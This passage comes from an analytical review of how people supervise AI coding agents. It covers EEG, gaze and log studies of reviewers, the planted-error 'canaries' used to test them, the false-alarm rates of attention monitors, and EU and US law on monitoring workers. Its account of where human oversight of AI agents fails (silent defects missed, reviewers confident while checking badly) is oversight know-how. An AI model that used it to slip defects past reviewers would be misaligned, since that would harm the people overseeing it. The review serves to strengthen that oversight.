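People can also underestimate their own effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short programs with or without a chatbot. Every three to five seconds a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button on one finger. Slower responses on this secondary task suggest less spare capacity.

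Students responded 11.2 percent more slowly with the chatbot, but their NASA-TLX ratings did not change. White and colleagues had excluded periods when students were typing, which would have physically delayed the button presses. Responses were also 6.9 percent slower in the quiz that followed, when nobody had the chatbot. White and colleagues interpret this as a lasting negative effect of using AI. Students who had skimmed the code may instead have understood it less well and had to work harder on the questions. Most quiz scores were close to the maximum, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

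These students were using AI to understand code, not supervising an agent that acted for them. Most other recent studies have the same limitation. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025), for example, used fNIRS to study people collaborating with a language model. Few studies have measured developers' cognitive load during real AI-supported work of any kind, as *Beyond Productivity* (2026) points out, and even fewer have examined supervision.

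### Brain activity and gaze during supervision

*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) is the EEG study closest to supervision. Eleven students each did two 20-minute programming sessions, one with a chat assistant that suggested changes for them to apply and one with an agent that edited the files itself after they told it what they wanted. Each student worked on their own project in one session and on unfamiliar code in the other. The researchers measured load as the natural logarithm of the theta/alpha ratio relative to rest, so 0 is the resting level.

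| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 0.67 (group B, 6 people) | 0.94 (group A, 3 people) |
| Unfamiliar code | 0.25 (group A, 5 people) | 0.49 (group B, 6 people) |

Schutz and colleagues conclude that load was higher with the agent on both kinds of project, but each row of the table compares different people. The six students in group B had a lower load with the agent (0.49) than with the chat assistant (0.67), presumably because they used the agent on unfamiliar code, where load was generally lower. In group A, load was much higher with the agent, but only three of the five members had usable EEG from the agent session.

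Averaging the two groups' differences cancels out the effect of the project, if that effect is the same in both groups. After averaging, load is about 0.26 higher with the agent, which corresponds to a theta/alpha ratio about 29 percent higher. The same calculation gives a larger difference, about 0.44, between students' own projects and unfamiliar code. The study had too few people to show that agents increase workload, but the result is a reason to run a larger one. Schutz and colleagues treat the EEG results as descriptive.

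The study also reports that students were indifferent to the outcome when they used the agent. The evidence is that alpha power was about equal on the left and right sides of the forehead, which could just as well mean that the measure detected nothing.

The screen recordings give clearer results. Students read the code in about a third of the cycles between prompts when they used the agent, compared with about two-thirds when they used the chat assistant. With the agent, they more often just checked whether the app worked. The researchers found this important change in how people supervise without using the EEG.

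In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as written by a language model. Reviewers spent up to 60 percent longer looking at labelled code when it was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the study used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. An earlier study described in *GazeCopilot* (2025) found that developers who didn't know a language model was involved were more likely to overlook logic flaws.

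Khojah and colleagues put faults in the files but did not score whether reviewers found them. The extra looking could therefore reflect useful care, suspicion or difficulty. A monitor that counted longer gazes as better supervision would be based on an assumption this study did not test.

### Reviewers who check but miss the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) scored what people found. They distinguish how carefully people think they checked (perceived oversight), what they did to check (behavioural oversight) and whether they found and fixed the defect (effective oversight).

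Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Smart glasses recorded gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and software logged what participants typed and tested. After each task, participants filled in the NASA-TLX and rated their confidence and thoroughness.

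They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Lack of activity was rarely the reason:

- in 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required automatic check;
- in 40, they examined a risk relevant to the task;
- in 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect;
- in 30, they recognised it;
- in 26, they fixed it (they fixed the other two without going through all of these steps).

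In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. A reviewer could be alert and work hard but still not think of that test. Six beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though both groups were small. Even a perfect marker of engagement would therefore miss many failures of supervision.

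Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had failed to fix the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative when compared within the same person. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

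The sensors most likely to be acceptable in an office were of little use in distinguishing fixed defects from missed ones. Heart and breathing measures did not separate the two, and the gaze results were contradictory. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect, but the sixteen who fixed one defect and missed one made more in the task where they fixed it. These measures were averaged over whole tasks, which could hide a brief lapse, and nobody wore an EEG headset.

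Time spent on the task was a much better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62 percent against 43 percent), which may reflect reading and thinking. But some of the extra time came after they found the defect, when they had to fix it and may have waited while the agent tried. The study doesn't separate the time before the discovery from the time after.

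A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 that came after an intervening correct task. The 11 cases come from just six people, so the result needs to be replicated.

### Longo's five parts for a reviewer of coding agents

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded nearly everything that Longo's framework requires, although they did not set out to test it. For a professional who reviews the work of several coding agents, the five parts could look like this:

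| Part | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological signals | EEG or heart rate, relative to the reviewer's own baseline | Typing, talking and stress also change the signals |
| Surroundings | Noise, messages, meetings | Much of the distraction may come from the agents themselves |
| Task performance | Planted errors caught, time to a decision | Some errors are much harder to find than others |
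| Continuous recording | Sensors, screen and agent logs on one clock | Reviews last anywhere from seconds to an hour |
| Self-report | Experience and sleep beforehand, effort and thoroughness after each batch | People can feel confident about work they checked badly |

Suppose a reviewer misses one planted error at 11:10 and another at 15:40. In the minutes before 11:10, frontal theta and heart rate are high, three agents are waiting for answers and six messages have arrived. Before 15:40, alpha is high, nobody has interrupted for an hour and the reviewer has approved 12 changes in a row. The performance score is the same both times, but the other data suggest overload in the morning and disengagement in the afternoon. Running fewer agents at once might help with overload, while a break or a different task would be better for disengagement.

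That is the main benefit of combining the measures. This explanation is still only a hypothesis about two events, and the reviewer may not have known enough to spot either error. Under the framework, the researchers would check whether the same pattern came before other misses and was absent when the reviewer caught errors.

It makes more sense to treat the number of agents running as task demand than as part of the surroundings, because following the agents is the supervisor's job. The record would then need a new sub-task whenever an agent started or finished, which could be every few minutes with four busy agents.

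### Planted errors as a measure of performance

People who mostly watch, like the electricity dispatcher on a quiet shift, produce little performance to measure. Planted errors help because they give these people something to detect, and the researcher already knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

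Planted errors produce data slowly. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 in a week, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. Reliably detecting a fall from 70 to 50 percent takes about 90 planted errors before the fall and 90 after it. At two a day, each set takes about nine weeks. Planted errors are therefore useful for comparing two review procedures across a team, but not for detecting that one person lost concentration at a particular moment.

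Planted errors also take up working time. If each one takes five minutes to catch and report, two a day take up ten minutes of every reviewer's time, and someone has to write them. More seriously, a planted error that the reviewer misses could reach the finished product. Anthropic avoided this in its experiment by changing only the text that testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran. With a code change, the system would have to remove the error automatically after approval, before anyone built on the code.

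Realism is harder to achieve. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed between 8 and 75 percent of silent defects, depending on the task. If the easy errors come in the morning and the hard ones in the afternoon, a monitor trained on the results could misclassify difficulty as fatigue. Researchers would need to rotate the errors among reviewers and times of day. The errors should also resemble those that agents actually make, which change as the agents improve.

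If real errors occur in one of every 200 changes, planting errors in one of every 20 would probably make reviewers more suspicious, and the measured catch rate would be too high. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may also start looking for that kind of error, or stop trusting an agent that deserves trust.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted errors in a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. For example, a student who needed to count up might see a suggestion to count down. Among 55 students, those who accepted more suggestions by pressing Tab also accepted more of the planted errors, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is to be expected, because a student who accepts almost every suggestion will accept most of the planted errors too. The time students spent looking at a suggestion was only weakly correlated with missing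 planted errors (−0.26). The students were writing programs with AI help, not supervising agents.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a company fits a reviewer with a sensor that classifies each minute of an eight-hour day as engaged or disengaged. The day has 480 one-minute windows. If the reviewer is disengaged for 5 percent of them, that is 24 minutes, and the other 456 are fine. A monitor that detects 90 percent of the disengaged minutes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others gives

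true alarms = 24 × 0.90 = 21.6,

false alarms = 456 × 0.10 = 45.6.

About 22 alarms are right and 46 are wrong, so only about a third are correct. The reviewer gets an alarm every seven minutes on average. The monitor classifies 90 percent of the minutes correctly, whereas a monitor that never gave an alarm would classify 95 percent correctly.

| Time disengaged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
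|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 22 | 46 | 32% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 22 | 5 | 83% |
| 5% | 70% | 30% | 17 | 137 | 11% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 86 | 38 | 69% |

The third row may be closest to current practice. In a laboratory task with calibration, Schroeder's models were about 69 percent accurate at telling neighbouring levels of MATB apart in new people, and detecting disengagement in an office may be harder. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few lapses, because raising the hit rate to 100 percent in the first row would add only two true alarms.

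Requiring two alarms in a row would not remove false alarms that have a lasting cause, such as a loose electrode or a naturally strong alpha rhythm. It would also miss lapses that last only a few seconds.

The 46 false alarms would do less harm if each one, instead of interrupting the reviewer, added the current code change to a list for a colleague to recheck. They would then mainly take up the colleague's time. A daily summary would interrupt nobody, but it would come too late to stop a bad approval.

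### Estimating workload from the platform

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating an operator's load from data the workplace already produces, as an alternative to body sensors. Its example is a submarine technician who operates the combat system and also reviews an AI's explanations of security alerts from a network of nearly 1,000 devices.

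Simple rules would set the load level. For instance, load would count as high if there were more than 15 nearby vessels on the tracking display, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. A separate estimate covers how exposed the submarine is to cyberattack, mainly through its outside communications. The system shows the technician fewer minor alerts when load is high, and lowers the threshold for showing them when exposure is high. The AI handles some alerts alone. For others, it has the technician check one step or all of its reasoning, or passes the alert to experts on shore if communications allow.

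This needs no electrodes or calibration for each person. But the rules measure task demand rather than workload, so an exhausted technician and a fresh one would get the same score. The proposal also treats low load as spare capacity, which is a mistake if the technician is drowsy during a quiet watch. Conklin and colleagues would have people review a sample of alerts even when the AI could handle them, which could catch some of these lapses. They have not tested the system, and say it has yet to be shown whether such data predict how well people review.

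An office version could count the agents running, the changes waiting for review and the lines in each change. These counts would take almost no effort to collect, and they would have helped explain the missed error at 11:10 in the earlier example.

### Review time, scrolling and caught errors

The review software can also record what the person does, which can show more clearly than any brain signal that they did not read a change. For example, someone who approves a 600-line change after 40 seconds did not read it, since that would require reading 15 lines a second, and someone who never scrolled past line 200 did not see the rest.

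Logs are much better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. A change can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else. Even a very short review may be justified if the change only renames a variable. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest looking for trends, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or review times that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

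They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which also raises legal questions, and that people may adapt to whatever it measures. If an employer sets a minimum review time of five minutes, a reviewer can leave the window open for that long. The number of errors a reviewer catches is harder to fake if reviewers don't know which errors were planted.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show | Cost |
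|---|---|---|---|
| Review time and scrolling | That someone approved code without reading it | Whether they understood what they saw | Very low |
| Planted errors | How often reviewers catch a known type of error | When a particular lapse began | Moderate |
| Vibration task | Changes in spare capacity during a task | Whether the review was any good | Moderate, and it interrupts |
| Watch or eye tracker | Changes in arousal or where a person looks | Effective supervision, on the evidence so far | Moderate |
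| EEG | Possibly effort or drowsiness | Whether the reviewer chose the right test | High |

Sensors could still be useful when the logs look normal, for instance if a reviewer scrolls through every line at a reasonable speed while thinking about something else. A study could test this by training one model on the logs alone and another on the logs and sensor data together, then comparing how well they predict which planted errors people will miss, using people and days left out of the training data. The sensors would be worth considering only if they clearly improved the prediction. None of these studies made that comparison. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, and found that time on task separated caught from missed defects far better than data from the watch or the glasses did.

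## Consent, privacy and the law on monitoring workers

A brain or heart recording contains information about a worker's body, some of it unrelated to the job, whereas a review log records what the worker did with a code change.

### What a recording can reveal

An ECG recorded to measure heart rate variability can also show an irregular heart rhythm, and an EEG can show signs of epilepsy. Resting heart rate usually rises during pregnancy, so a few months of readings could suggest that an employee is pregnant before she has told anyone at work. A workload monitor may also detect the effects of poor sleep or stress at home.

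A single workload score reveals little about a worker's health, but a year of baseline readings can reveal more because it can show slow changes. Removing names from the data gives limited protection, because a model can learn to recognise people from their EEG.

Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) describes products already on sale that track workers' attention, concentration and stress from brain and body data.

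### Why an employee's consent counts for little

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. Workers can't easily consent freely when the person asking sets their pay and shifts. If nine out of ten dispatchers agree to wear a headset, the manager knows who refused and may wonder why. The GDPR's explanatory notes advise against relying on consent when there is a clear imbalance of power.

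Informed consent is also difficult because nobody can tell a dispatcher who agrees to a workload score what a better model might infer from the same recording in five years.

Consent to monitoring means more if workers can refuse without consequences and their manager never learns who refused. An employer could arrange this by having an outside occupational health service run the scheme.

### The safety case and the objections

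The case for monitoring is strongest when one person's lapse could kill people and nobody else is there to notice it, as with a pilot flying alone. European air traffic controllers already have to judge for themselves when to stop work, and a warning from a sensor could help them decide. Even several false alarms a flight might be acceptable if each one takes only a few seconds of the pilot's time.

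False alarms do more harm when a manager sees them. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one reviewer as disengaged in 12 percent of her attentive minutes and a colleague in 8 percent of his, perhaps because the reviewer has a naturally strong alpha rhythm. Over 20 working days with 456 attentive minutes each, it would wrongly flag about 1,090 minutes for the reviewer and 730 for the colleague. She would appear to lose focus 50 percent more often than he does, and a longer record would only make the difference look more reliable.

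Monitoring can also cause some of the strain it is meant to detect. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, warns that continuous monitoring with wearables may increase stress at work. A worker anxious about their score may have a faster heartbeat, which the monitor could count as workload.

Workers also have reason to fear that their employer will find other uses for the data. For example, a company that recorded alertness for safety may consult the records when choosing whom to dismiss.

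### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the ban, but they are not binding. The EU Court of Justice has the final say on how the ban is interpreted, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

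The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which it interprets broadly to include EEG, heartbeats, eye tracking and the way a person types. The ban does not cover inferring someone's mood from the content of their messages. The Commission also interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban applies in vehicles and virtual workspaces and covers contractors and job applicants.

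The AI Act classes pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A drowsiness alarm of this kind therefore falls outside the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and doesn't need the safety exception.

The exception is narrow. Medical use means treatment with certified medical devices or help for people with conditions such as autism, and does not include screening staff for burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, not property. The employer must show that the monitoring is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work, and must limit how long it lasts and whom it covers.

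One of the Commission's examples resembles monitoring for overload and disengagement. An employer may not use AI devices to measure employees' anxiety or boredom unless stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, for example when someone works with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to assess performance.

### Where a workload or disengagement score falls

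The Commission's examples do not make clear whether the ban covers a mental workload score. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment. Workload is not an emotion, so a score that measured only workload should fall outside the ban. However, the usual markers also respond to stress. When a company puts a product on the market, a footnote in the guidelines extends the ban to technology that can infer emotions. A headset that reports both workload and stress would be hard to defend in an ordinary office.

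A disengagement score is at greater risk of falling under the ban. The Commission treats measuring employees' boredom as banned, along with inferring students' interest and attention. Global Workplace Law & Policy also argues that attentiveness, focus and boredom are relevant to the ban. Renaming boredom "underload" would probably not avoid the ban, since the Commission rejects attempts to get around it by calling an emotion an attitude.

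The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not count a system that detects when a driver "loses focus" as emotion recognition. The draft's examples of losing focus are drowsiness, falling asleep and sudden health problems. The ban on emotion recognition at work therefore does not cover detecting that a driver is asleep, although it does cover detecting that an office worker is bored. It is less clear whether the ban covers detecting that a supervisor is awake but thinking about something else.

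The safety exception could cover a pilot or dispatcher whose lapse might endanger lives, but it would rarely cover someone who reviews code. Even if the code controlled a medical device, the employer would have to explain why it was not enough to track review times and test whether the reviewer catches planted errors.

The AI Act also lists "high-risk" uses, which are legal but carry extra duties. These include emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover, and AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. According to the draft guidelines, systematic monitoring or evaluation is enough to qualify, whether or not it affects pay. A system that scores reviewers from logs alone, without body signals, could therefore be high-risk.

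The table gives the most likely reading for an employer's system.

| Score | Ban on inferring emotions | High-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness, to prevent accidents | Outside | Not as emotion recognition, but possibly as worker monitoring |
| Workload from EEG or heart rate | Probably outside if it doesn't infer stress | Probably, if it tracks individual workers |
| Stress from heart rate | Inside, unless stress creates a specific danger | Yes, where the exception applies |
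| Boredom or mind wandering from EEG | Boredom inside, mind wandering unclear; the same exception | Probably, where legal |
| Disengagement from review times | Probably outside, but typing rhythm counts as biometric | Probably, as worker monitoring |

### What applies in December 2026

EU lawmakers changed several of the dates in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main dates for monitoring workers are now:

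- 2 February 2025: the ban on inferring emotions at work took effect.
- 2 August 2026: employers had to start telling people when they use a permitted emotion recognition system on them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments generally left the transparency duties at this date.
- 2 December 2027: the duties for listed high-risk uses, including worker monitoring, will take effect.
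- 2 August 2028: the same duties will take effect for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

The postponed duties include Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk AI. It requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, override the output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers before it uses high-risk AI on them.

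Article 14 is mainly about the design of the AI system and does not require employers to measure whether an overseer is alert. An employer might still argue that a headset helps keep oversight effective.

Employers already have a weaker duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July amendments they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

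Under the new dates, a company that puts a monitoring product on the market before 2 December 2027 can generally go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities that use such products have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The ban on inferring emotions has no grace period.

### Privacy law in Europe and the United States

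Article 9 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act, gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify a person. This definition of biometric data is narrower than the AI Act's, as the European Commission notes, so EEG used only to estimate workload wouldn't qualify. It could still be health data if it reveals something about the person's health. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A fatigue alarm can therefore fall outside the AI Act's ban and still need a justification under Article 9.

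The possible justifications include explicit consent and necessity under employment law. Necessity is usually the stronger justification at work, but it requires a specific law or collective agreement. The Commission states in a footnote that emotion recognition systems at work also require consent under data protection law. This seems too sweeping, because the GDPR offers other justifications and an employee's consent is often invalid.

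Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but most of these laws protect consumers rather than employees. Colorado's 2024 law covers data from the brain and from the nerves in the rest of the body, but only if a company uses the data to identify someone. The state's privacy act also excludes people acting as employees. Connecticut's act, which lawmakers extended to neural data in 2025, has a similar exclusion.

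California's privacy act regulates larger businesses and covers their employees. Since 2025 it has treated neural data as sensitive, which gives people some rights to limit how the data is used but does not require the employer to ask for consent first. The act's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information". EEG recordings clearly qualify, but pulse readings from a watch probably don't, even if the watch's software uses them to estimate the same mental state.

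UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader. It protects neural data and other information that could reveal mental states (UK National Commission for UNESCO, 2026), so it could also apply to heart rate and gaze. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile employees, and stresses explicit consent and transparency (Smedley, 2025). But it is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*), and explicit consent does not remove the imbalance of power between employer and employee.

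### Design choices that reduce harm

Where the law permits monitoring, employers have a lot of freedom over how the monitor works. The table compares five choices they can make. The comparison is based on how each choice would work in practice, not on experiments.

| Choice | Harm it reduces | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Others searching the raw signal for signs of illness | The score can still leave the device |
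| Feedback to the worker alone | Discipline and pressure from managers | Nobody can step in if the worker is asleep |
| Team-level reporting | Singling out individuals | Small teams can give individuals away |
| Short retention | Inferences about health over months, and later reuse | Less evidence after an accident or in a dispute |
| No use in appraisal | Penalties based on noisy scores | Managers can't forget what they have seen |

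Team averages can reveal an individual's score. Suppose four people have an average disengagement score of 0.50 on Monday. On Tuesday one of them is away and the other three average 0.40. If those three scored about the same on both days, the absent person's score on Monday was about 4 × 0.50 − 3 × 0.40 = 0.80. Larger groups and monthly reports make this harder to calculate. Reporting only team results also doesn't avoid the AI Act's ban, because the Commission considers it illegal to track a team's emotional tone by inferring emotions from video calls.

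Showing results only to the worker can ease the legal restrictions on monitoring but does not remove them all. The European Commission would allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach the personnel department and do not affect the person's job. However, its 2026 draft classes a smartwatch that monitors mood as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results.

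Processing recordings only on each worker's device makes it harder to improve accuracy as Schroeder's models for new people did, by using recordings from similar participants. Deleting raw EEG early conflicts less with accuracy, because a monitor that uses z-scores needs to keep only a mean and a standard deviation for each marker.

For a job where a lapse could kill someone, a reasonable monitoring system would process the signal on the device, warn the operator first, and alert a colleague only if the operator doesn't respond. That colleague should be able to take over the controls and have no say in the operator's appraisal. The system would delete the raw signal at the end of the shift unless there had been an accident.
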